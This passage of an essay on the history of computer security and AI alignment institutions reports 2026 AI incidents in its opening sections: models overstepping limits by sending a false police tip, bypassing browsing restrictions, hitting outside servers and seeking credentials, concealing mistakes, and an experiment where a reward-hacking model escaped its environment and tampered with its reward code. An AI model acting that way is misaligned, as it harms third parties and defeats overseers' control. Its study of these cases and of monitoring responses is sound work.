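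According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the testers instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Like the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner, they had written a rule that missed a case, and the model encountered that case while doing its job.

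The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in the second week of October, more than eleven weeks after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most accounts give the delay as two months.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October, with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper describes models that ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data they were not entitled to and bypassed limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious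 than those of the summer. It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access during a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause also covered evaluation of these models and any use of them with tools.

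The public heard about it at the end of that week, within hours of another disclosure. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites while gathering information. In one case they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, found no sign that the agents had disclosed anything secret, and counted the pause in training as the company's second in three months.

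OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced the restart about three weeks later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's eleven-day pause in frontier training is fairly good evidence of respect for alignment. The pause was short, but the company stopped its most valuable work over a model's behaviour that had hurt nobody. A concession by an outsider would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

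### What the companies changed

After the July cases, Anthropic paused the cybersecurity tests that outside groups ran on its unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the riskier parts of its training. It built a monitor that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asked every outside group that tests models with reduced safeguards to follow a common set of practices, and arranged to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

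These measures dealt mainly with cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also began changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

OpenAI changed its rules for disclosure before the September pause. On 16 September it published six more incidents, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no right to use or sent files to public websites. The earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before it was disclosed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI introduced at the same time. Any employee can report a suspected case. The company aims to disclose a case within six business days if it is ready for publication, or within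 twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other organisations, may take longer. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably have been one of these.

After the pause, OpenAI changed how it trains models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

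OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Other industries where failures kill people already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce some structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. A safety case somewhat resembles the evidence that manufacturers assembled for the Orange Book, but OpenAI has so far assessed its own arguments instead of having to persuade a government evaluator, as the manufacturers did.

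### Security failures or alignment failures

Most of these changes are security engineering. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts say basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, saying that the company had lacked sufficient controls but that its models had also improved faster than it expected.

Anthropic blamed its July cases on poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, and the models may have interpreted later evidence of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing this. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm outside the test to complete a narrow task. The company was still investigating how much the models had understood. It conceded that the tests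 had contributed, since it had told Claude there was no internet access when there was.

The two explanations lead to different spending. If the only problem was an open connection, the fix is to close it, and the money goes to people who build secure test environments. If the model's readiness to use the connection was also a problem, someone has to find out what causes it.

Anthropic made a start on this by deliberately training a large model on 80 of its own training environments, all with faults that let a model earn its reward by cheating. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations where another AI system stood in for the outside world, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the program that calculated its reward. In these simulations, Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

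This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it reckless in other situations. It is much weaker evidence about the cause of the real incidents, because the experimenters used a higher concentration of faults than normal training contained. Anthropic thinks such faults contributed but were not the only cause. It was already working on them before July. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for repair.

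The Morris worm led to a response team but little research. The 2026 incidents quickly led to some alignment research as well, though a company did this work internally. An outside laboratory would have had trouble running the same experiment, which required a large model and real training environments known to be faulty.

### What governments did

Governments took several steps in the autumn of 2026 that look like responses to the incidents, and other rules were already in place.

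| Step | Date | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Law of 2024 | None, since it came first |
| California's duty to report | Signed September 2025 | None, since it came first |
| New York's duty to report | Signed December 2025 | None, since it came first |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Possible, through the Hugging Face case |
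| US task force | 4 October 2026 | Likely, but mixed with other causes |
| Extra £120 million for AISI | October 2026 | Possible |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Likely for the promise to share alerts |

The legal duties are the firmest of these, and the incidents played no part in creating them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which existed by May 2026, covers how the company would meet such rules.

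These laws would not have covered most of these incidents. Nearly every kind of critical incident in California's definition involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, and this counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition also centres on serious harm to people, property or vital services. A false tip in a spam folder doesn't qualify under either definition, and a research model's brief connection to the internet probably doesn't either. The companies disclosed these events voluntarily. Chen told Axios that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards.

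It is hard to tell how much the incidents influenced the American government, which was already worried about what AI models could do to other people's computers. In June 2026, before any of these incidents became public, it had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). On 14 September, after the Hugging Face case, President Trump still called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Less than three weeks later, the Washington Examiner reported that he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. OpenAI's pause, the news about federal websites and a summit with Xi Jinping all came between those two statements. It would be surprising if the incidents had no influence, but Trump also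 said after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

At that summit the two presidents agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Axios reported a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. OpenAI announced its pause the same week, too late to have prompted the agreement, since officials normally prepare such agreements well in advance. The Hugging Face case might have contributed to it.

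Britain's extra £120 million for AISI is more than four times what the Alignment Project had for its sixty projects, though AISI also has to pay for testing. AISI had seen one of the incidents in its own laboratory, which must have helped its case for more money. But the British government already funded AISI much better than the United States funded CAISI, and might have raised its budget even without the incidents.

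The Paris Call and the US–China channel are the only steps governments took that autumn that deal directly with incidents. In the Paris Call, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text sets no deadlines. A company that signed could therefore keep quiet about an incident for eleven weeks without clearly breaking its promise.

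### The conditions of 1988

The worm led to CERT within five weeks because many people had noticed it, capable experts were available, a sponsor could act alone and the proposed remedy required little of anyone else. More than four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the steps taken in response had not produced a comparable team that any organisation could call when an AI system misbehaves on its computers. In the case of AI, some of the four conditions hold much better than others.

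The incidents made national news, and Condon calls the Hugging Face case "notorious". But people noticed the worm because it stopped their work, whereas the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had written to them. The public mostly sees what developers decide to publish. Exceptions include AISI's own report and a claim by Transluce, an independent evaluator, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the claim. Because disclosure is mostly left to developers, one that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will usually look worse than one that does neither.

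There are experts too, at the companies, at AISI and at groups such as METR. Programmers in 1988 could take the worm apart without asking anyone, but an outsider who wants to know why Claude wrote to the police needs the test records and preferably access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic withheld some details for good reasons, including requests from the organisations affected. As a result, the people who know most about each incident work for the company that caused it.

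Even so, the companies have already benefited from sharing information. Anthropic found its July cases because OpenAI had published its own, and later used OpenAI's account to design some of its simulations. A response team could make this sharing routine by warning all other developers as soon as one reports a new kind of failure.

Several bodies could pay for such a team. AISI has the money, the staff and good relations with the developers, and it has no power to punish them. Clayton's task force has more authority, but it answers to the head of American intelligence, so companies and foreign victims may hesitate to confide in it. The companies could also pay for the team themselves. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI says it will work on common standards with other frontier laboratories "with or without government support". There are more possible sponsors than there were in 1988, so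 each may be waiting for another to act.

The remedy could be as modest as it was then: a small office, open at all hours, that takes reports in confidence, warns other developers and finds the right expert. Nobody would have to slow down or change a product. OpenAI's six-day and twelve-day limits could serve as a first draft of its rules. Much of the public discussion has instead focused on larger remedies. Anthropic wants a verifiable arrangement for all developers to pace their work together, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for common rules on transparency and stronger public testing. Either might do far more good than a response team. But both need many parties to act at once, as did the national plans that failed after the worm. Delaying the small remedy until the large ones are ready would therefore be a mistake.

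### Whether to wait for incidents

Some people in a young field half hope for an accident because they think nothing else will make others take it seriously. There is a reasonable case for this. The events of 2026 did very little harm, and they eased the evidence dilemma, the difficulty of funding protection against harm that nobody has yet seen. A few agencies had to check their records, and a police department received a false message. In response, two companies rebuilt their controls, and one of them ran a new experiment on the origins of recklessness. If failures grow gradually as models improve, a field can learn from the small ones in time to prevent the large ones.

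The objection is that the failures may not arrive in order of size. Every site that caught the Morris worm could clean its machines and carry on, but a sufficiently capable AI system that escaped its developers' control might leave nobody able to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that governments need twenty incidents before they build the necessary institutions, and that each incident has a 1 percent chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting through all twenty without an irreversible one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The remaining 18 percent is too large a risk to accept knowingly, and the chance per incident would probably rise as models became more capable.

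People can also draw the wrong lesson from small incidents. The known incidents involved models whose actions left traces that somebody eventually found. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would leave fewer traces, and a company might take a quiet year as proof that its repairs had worked. Companies risk fixing each failure as it comes, as the web programmers in *Security Mindset* did with their yearly filters. Cutting off internet access during a test stops a model from sending false tips, but it doesn't make the model less inclined to send them.

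The main question is whether a dangerous system's early failures would be visible and recoverable. Nobody can answer it from one year's incidents, especially not from the ones companies chose to publish. It is sensible to make full use of small incidents when they happen and to avoid plans that depend on a big one happening.

The Anderson panel used everyday costs to make its case for computer security sixteen years before the Morris worm. AI companies now have similar costs to count, from halted training runs, reassigned engineers and tests run without internet access. Publishing what those eleven days in September cost OpenAI might do more to increase alignment budgets than another warning about catastrophe, and it wouldn't require anyone to be harmed first.

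## The Oakland symposium and the fight over publishing cryptography

Response teams brought jobs and procedures to computer security, but researchers also needed somewhere to publish. In computer science, selective conferences matter at least as much as journals. A committee of researchers reads each year's submissions and rejects most of them, and universities count acceptances when they hire and promote. Computer security's first lasting conference of this kind was the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (the IEEE is a professional society for engineers), which first met in Oakland, California, in April 1980. People in the field still call it "Oakland", although it moved to San Francisco in 2012.

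### From a workshop to a flagship

George Davida, then at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Rein Turn founded the IEEE committee behind the symposium. Davida recalled in a 2007 email, reproduced in the IEEE Security and Privacy Technical Committee's *History*, that the society approved the committee in about 1979 and was eager to get into the subject. Neumann and colleagues write that Davida and Stan Ames of MITRE organised the first meeting "more or less by the seat of their pants".

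About 50 people came. Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer (2014) compare the meeting to a traditional workshop, with invited papers and panels, and recall that the early participants thought they were on track to solve the computer security problem. The organisers later began issuing open calls for papers. In 1982 they gave out the papers before the meeting, and from 1984 the IEEE printed them in time for it. Some authors complained that the reviewers weren't always impartial, so the organisers introduced blind reviewing, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. By 2014 each paper went through up to three rounds of review before the committee met to decide.

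The symposium passed from people who needed secure systems to academics who study them. The early organisers came from the small circle that had run the military research programme. In 1982 Peter Neumann of SRI chose the symposium's programme, and Roger Schell, by then at the NSA's computer security centre, was general chair. The IEEE S&P website for 2026 lists a general chair from Northeastern University and programme chairs from Northeastern and the University of Toronto. The other organisers listed first are also at universities.

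According to the IEEE Security and Privacy Technical Committee's *History of the Security and Privacy Symposium*, attendance rose from 100 in 1982 to 345 in 1988, but was only 200 in 1994. Many of the figures for the 1990s are guesses, but a fall of that size is probably real. The end of the Cold War and competition from new conferences may have contributed to it. Attendance didn't grow well beyond its 1988 level until 2012. It was 739 in 2019 and 669 in 2025.

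The sponsors' interests also shaped the programme. Formal methods dominated from 1984. In 1988 the argument between McLean and Bell over System Z continued into the breaks, and the next speaker lost part of his audience to it. That year Clark Weissman gave a much-praised talk on Blacker, a system for protecting a military network, but the paper was not cleared for publication until 1992. Neumann and his co-authors date the decline of formal methods at the symposium to 1989, when the programme included the MIT analysis of the Morris worm and several other papers on viruses and intruders.

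The symposium now has what Neumann and colleagues call "unusually high sway with tenure committees", the university panels that award permanent posts. All three had helped run it, so they aren't neutral, but they admit they can't fully explain its prestige. They also worry that because the symposium accepts so few papers, it may reject good ones by chance.

### Four conferences and a trade show

The government's own meeting, the National Computer Security Conference, was useful for meeting people, but a young professor could never make a reputation there. Neumann and his co-authors say it turned into a trade show and mention it as a warning to the symposium.

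Three other research conferences joined Oakland at the top of the field. USENIX, an association that began among users of the Unix operating system, held a security workshop in 1988 that became the USENIX Security Symposium. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) started its Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in 1993, according to Focus Taiwan's *NYCU CCS Hosts Two Premier International Cybersecurity Conferences* (2025). The Internet Society runs the third, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

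An unofficial list, zhangzhangup's *Computer-Security-Conference-Acceptance-Rate*, shows how fast all four have grown.

| Conference | Papers submitted, 2013 | Accepted | Papers submitted, 2024 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | 315 | 38 | 1,449 | 258 |
| CCS | 530 | 105 | 1,964 | 331 |
| USENIX Security | 277 | 44 | 2,276 | 417 |
| NDSS | 250 | 47 | 694 | 140 |
| Total | 1,372 | 234 | 6,383 | 1,146 |

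The compiler warns that the list may contain errors. The totals also count a paper twice if its authors sent it to a second conference after a rejection. Still, submissions rose more than fourfold in eleven years, while the share accepted stayed at about 17 or 18 percent.

Submissions to NDSS then nearly doubled in a single year. *NDSS’25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports 1,311 valid submissions, of which the committee accepted 211. Its 167 members wrote 3,629 reviews, or about 22 each. The most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers was the security of machine learning, so part of the growth comes from AI. Organisers have started to limit submissions. For the 2027 meetings, USENIX allows each author at most seven papers per submission cycle, and IEEE S&P allows six. IEEE S&P also requires a year's wait before a rejected paper can be resubmitted.

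### How strangers can share a secret

Cryptography, the study of codes, was part of the Oakland symposium from the start. *1st S&P 1980*, the symposium's entry in the dblp index of computer science papers, lists 19 papers, about seven of them on cryptography. The subject had changed greatly in 1976.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by sending a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how strangers could agree on a key over a line that anyone might be tapping. With very small numbers, their method works like this:

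1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, 13, and a base, 2.
2. Alice secretly picks 5. She divides 2⁵ by 13 and sends Bob the remainder, 6.
3. Bob secretly picks 8. He divides 2⁸ by 13 and sends Alice the remainder, 9.
4. Alice divides 9⁵ by 13, and Bob divides 6⁸ by 13. Both get the remainder 3, because both calculations amount to dividing 2⁴⁰ by 13. Their shared key is 3.

An eavesdropper sees 13, 2, 6 and 9. The obvious way for her to get the key is to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 13. This is easy with 13, but with a prime of several hundred digits she can't try every power, and finding a shortcut appears to be very hard. Hellman's paper at the first Oakland symposium was about how hard a problem of this kind is.

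In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a practical system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number.

### A letter, two secrecy orders and a voluntary scheme

The NSA was used to employing almost all of America's serious cryptographers. In July 1977 the IEEE received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer, who warned that publishing work on cryptography and presenting it at international meetings might break arms export law. Meyer turned out to be an NSA employee, though the agency said he had written on his own initiative. The IEEE replied that authors were responsible for obeying the law.

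Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers that October at a conference at Cornell University. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman read the students' papers while they stood beside him. Nobody prosecuted them. At MIT, Rivest and his colleagues stopped mailing copies of their paper until lawyers had reviewed the matter, then sent them to the thousands of people who had asked.

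Then, in 1978, the government acted more directly by placing two patent applications under secrecy orders that forbade the inventors to discuss their own work. One application was for a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. The other was by Davida, who would soon help found the Oakland symposium. Both orders provoked protests, and the government withdrew them within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried negotiation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a committee that in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida, a member of the committee, remembers casting the only vote against the plan. Some researchers sent in papers, but the scheme never gave the NSA real control, and Davida wrote in 2007 that it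 "of course failed".

Funding might have given the NSA more control over publication than the law did. In 1980 the NSF told Adleman that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his research grant. Adleman refused because he feared the NSA would then have a say in what he published, and after some publicity the NSF paid for the work itself. Nearly all the systems researchers of the 1970s depended on the Defense Department for funding, so they could not have refused so easily.

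The cryptographers also won because they needed only pencils and ordinary computers. To stop them, the government would have had to restrict what they wrote and said, which is hard to do in the United States. Alignment researchers who experiment on frontier models are in a weaker position, because a company can stop their work by withholding the model. The NSA had reason to worry, since foreign governments could read the same journals. But open research also produced the methods that now protect banking and shopping on the Internet, and an agency focused mainly on intelligence was in a poor position to foresee their value.

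### The cryptographers leave Oakland

Relations between the cryptographers and the systems researchers were distant. At the 1981 symposium, the cryptographers on one panel left together for a private discussion and missed the next session, on operating systems and formal methods. Neumann, who ran the 1982 programme, put cryptography, operating systems and formal methods on a single panel.

By then cryptographers had another conference, Crypto, which first met in Santa Barbara in 1981. At the second meeting, in 1982, David Chaum founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Neumann and his co-authors think the Oakland meetings may have inspired both Crypto and the IACR. The dispute over publication probably gave cryptographers another reason to want their own organisation.

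The IACR now runs several conferences and journals. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) explains that a public committee reviews most work in the field, with at least three reviewers for each paper. The most theoretical work stayed at Crypto, but applied cryptography later returned to Oakland. The 2026 Oakland meeting took place in cooperation with the IACR, according to SoS-VO's *47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*.

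### What it means for a code to be secure

The first public-key systems had no precise definition of security. Suppose a broker encrypts either "buy" or "sell" with a client's public key, and the system always encrypts the same message the same way. A spy can encrypt both words with that key, see which result matches the broker's, and so learn the message without breaking the encryption in the usual sense.

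In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, proposed a definition that rules this out. One common form of it is a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length and the system encrypts one of them at random. The system is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a noticeably better than even chance of guessing which one was encrypted.

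They also gave a system that meets the definition, provided that a certain problem is hard. The receiver publishes N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y chosen so that it is not a square modulo N (it isn't the remainder left when a whole number is squared and divided by N). To encrypt a single binary digit, the sender picks a new random number r, with no factor in common with N, and sends

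- r² mod N for a 0, which is always a square;
- y·r² mod N for a 1, which is never a square.

With N = 21 and y = 5, a 0 is encrypted as 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 as 5, 17 or 20. The receiver knows the primes, 3 and 7, and can quickly check whether the number is a square. If y is chosen properly and N is very large, an eavesdropper without the primes has no known quick way to check. Anyone who could reliably tell encrypted 0s from encrypted 1s could also tell these squares from non-squares, so the system is secure if telling them apart is hard. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction.

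The system was far too inefficient for everyday use because it encrypted each digit as a number hundreds of digits long. It was important because it made the safety of a code a question about how much computing a task requires, which was already the central question of theoretical computer science. Theorists could now work on cryptography without leaving their field, and a new result in cryptography was also a result in theory.

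The leading theory conferences rejected Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff's paper on zero-knowledge proofs three times before one accepted it in 1985. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 1993 the paper shared the first Gödel Prize, the main award for papers in theoretical computer science.

The Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, came later.

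| Year of award | Winners | Main work | Years between work and award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | RSA, 1977 | 25 |
| 2012 | Goldwasser and Micali | Definitions and proofs of security, from 1982 | 30 |
| 2015 | Diffie and Hellman | Public-key cryptography, 1976 | 39 |

These awards clearly show the wider discipline's respect, but all three were for cryptography. On the occasion of the 2002 award, Shamir predicted that over the next ten years "the non-crypto part of security will remain a mess".

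### The limits of cryptographic proof

Cryptographic proofs have weaknesses, even though other researchers often hold up cryptography as a model for the rest of security. Herley and van Oorschot review several of these weaknesses in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They cite the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who found cases where the proof guaranteed almost no security at the recommended key sizes.

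For example, suppose the underlying problem takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps to solve, and the reduction turns any attack into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The proof therefore doesn't show that the system is safe, although it may be.

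Attackers can also do things that the definition leaves out. Researchers had proved that a version of SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, was secure. Others then broke it by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching how the receiving machine reported errors. The proof had assumed that all errors looked alike. Covert channels caused much the same problem for the Bell–LaPadula model.

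### Whether security is a science

By 2010 computer security had conferences, journals and a standing programme at the NSF. But the Defense Department, its oldest patron, said that year that the field "does not have a firm scientific basis", and asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, for advice. The agenda in SoS-VO's *JASON 2010 Summer Study* lists the first briefing after the introductions as "Cyber Security — Is Science Possible?"

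JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) concluded that there was every reason to think ordinary theory and experiment would work in the field. The group did not, however, find laws of nature like those of physics, because people build the systems and attackers keep changing their methods. Its first priority was experiments that others could repeat, with clear descriptions of the starting conditions, permitted attacks and security goals. At the time, conferences did not treat repeatability as a main test for accepting a paper.

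Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University were less satisfied when they presented their review at the Oakland symposium in 2017. They complained mainly about claims that no observation could refute.

| Claim | What would confirm it? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| This system is secure | Nothing, since an attack may come tomorrow | A successful attack |
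| This system is insecure | A successful attack | Nothing, since nobody can show that it is secure |
| A system must do X to be secure | No number of examples | Only a system known to be secure without X, which nobody can identify |

The last kind of claim does the most practical harm. An attack can show that a defence is not enough, but nothing can show that a defence is unnecessary, so organisations keep adding defences and rarely drop any. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of rules requiring passwords to contain capitals, digits and special characters. Robert Morris, the father of the worm's author, and Ken Thompson recommended such variety in the late 1970s because people were choosing ordinary words. The rules seemed likely to make people choose something close to random. But Morris and Thompson also advised storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to check whether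 people did. When researchers finally measured the effect, they found that the rules didn't work as expected.

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same asymmetry. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk argues that only a formal model can show that attacks are impossible, because no experiment can. Herley and van Oorschot reply that a proof can't show it either, because it is about a mathematical system and attackers face a real one. The broken version of SSH is evidence for their view.

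Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to the standard itself, Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. They point out that later philosophers found it inadequate as an account of how scientists work. Biologists, for instance, mostly explain mechanisms and don't need universal laws. They argue that security is already a science by that measure, and that people should ask why it produces unsatisfactory results.

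Spring and his co-authors are probably right that the label matters little, but their reply doesn't resolve the problem with the password rules. Even someone who rejects Popper's philosophy can think that somebody should have tested a rule before imposing it on millions of people. Such a test is possible if the claim is narrow enough. Nobody can refute "this rule is necessary for security", but a trial could refute "this rule halves the number of stolen accounts within a year".

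Alignment has the same asymmetry. Passing every test proves as little about a model's safety as a tiger team's failure to break in proved about a computer's security, and nobody can refute the claim that a developer must use a particular safeguard. Alignment researchers could avoid some of the trouble computer security had by stating in advance what a safeguard should change and by how much, while there are still few enough safeguards to test one at a time.

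Computer security evidently did not need to settle any of this to become established. In *A Vulnerable System*, a history of the field, Andrew Stewart argues that its debates became narrow before anyone understood the subject deeply. A former co-author of Stewart's, reviewing the book on the Shostack + Friends Blog, was at first taken aback that he called the field's best-known principles mantras, but came to agree. Being established may even slow this kind of correction, because an established field can write its untested beliefs into official standards. NIST, the American standards agency, stopped recommending the password rules in June 2017, nearly forty years after Morris and Thompson proposed them.

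## The Alignment Journal and the other venues for alignment research

Computer security researchers had their own conference by 1980, thirteen years after the Atlantic City session opened the subject to public discussion. Alignment researchers have waited longer. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues observed in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) that AI safety had "no independent conference". Its researchers met at workshops and panels attached to the large AI conferences. Fairness researchers in machine learning had also started with a workshop, but they had their own conference by then.

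By late 2026 alignment researchers had several places to publish, including the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October. It is less clear whether publishing in any of them gives an alignment researcher the standing that a computer security researcher gets from publishing at the Oakland symposium.

### Conferences, workshops and a forum

The big AI conferences publish most of the reviewed work on AI safety and AI ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identified 6,442 on safety or ethics. Three of the conferences specialise in these subjects, but they published only 1,603 papers in total. Even if all of those were relevant, at least three-quarters of the 6,442 appeared at general conferences. The table shows seven of the twelve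 venues and omits the five general conferences on language processing.

| Conference | Subject | Papers collected, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 15,407 |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 14,137 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 10,599 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 7,979 |
| FAccT | Fairness, accountability and transparency | 890 |
| AIES | AI, ethics and society | 583 |
| SaTML | Secure and trustworthy machine learning | 130 |

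The figures for NeurIPS and ICML leave out 2025. AAAI has also run a special track for alignment papers, so an author can submit to reviewers interested in the subject and still publish at a major conference. The IEEE, which runs the Oakland symposium, also runs SaTML, which covers safety, privacy and attacks on models.

Other meetings bring alignment researchers together but don't offer the same kind of publication. On 6 July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI held a workshop in Seoul for nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups. About four times as many people attended as at the first Oakland symposium. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the talks were about how unreliable the field's measurements still are. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for the AI safety and AI ethics communities.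 Roytburg and Miller praise it for trying to unite them, but point out that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Alignment researchers also publish a great deal on the Alignment Forum, a website that opened in 2018. Its founders said that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more thorough peer review. Pablo (2022) quotes their explanation in an Effective Altruism Forum entry.

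### Why start a journal

Eight years later, the people starting the Alignment Journal judged that the forum let researchers share work quickly but that the work often went without adequate review. According to the journal's April 2026 plans, a few popular posts get close scrutiny, while many others get little expert attention. Universities treat forum comments as informal, so an expert who spends a week checking an argument there gets no credit for it.

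The plans also list problems with the other venues. Workshops filter papers poorly, cost money to attend and don't provide a formal publication that helps a researcher's career. Machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in model capabilities, and their reviewers are rushed. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors, chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish papers as they were ready and to use reviewers from neighbouring disciplines who wouldn't attend an alignment meeting. They may add a conference later. They had already tried some of their ideas on the reviewed proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 meeting on mathematical approaches to alignment.

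Researchers in reinforcement learning reached a similar view after starting with a conference that had one deadline a year. In October 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced that it would accept papers for the conference all year round. Under the old system, organisers had to assign all the reviewers at once, so they often chose people who were available rather than people who knew the subject. The organisers also changed every year and took their experience with them. Researchers will still present accepted papers at the annual conference. Alignment researchers could copy this arrangement fairly easily, since they already hold meetings.

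### Paid reviewers and public summaries

Academic reviewers normally work for nothing. The Alignment Journal pays them, with a bonus for finishing early. The plans of April suggested $500 to $2,000 for most reviews and gave a possible scale:

- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper;
- double that amount for an excellent review;
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline;
- $300 for writing a public summary of the paper.

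A reviewer would earn $600 for a satisfactory review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the summary. The editors expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, which they compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

A small journal can afford to pay for reviews, but at $600 each, the 3,629 reviews for the NDSS security conference in 2025 would have cost nearly $2.2 million. Many government employees can't accept the money, including staff at Britain's AISI, who are among the better-qualified reviewers. The editors intended to let them direct it to a charity, but admitted that this is a much weaker incentive.

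Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper. If the paper is accepted, the journal plans to publish their names by default, so that careful reviewers get some public credit. One reviewer also writes a summary for readers, which the journal first called a "reviewer abstract" and now calls a "review summary".

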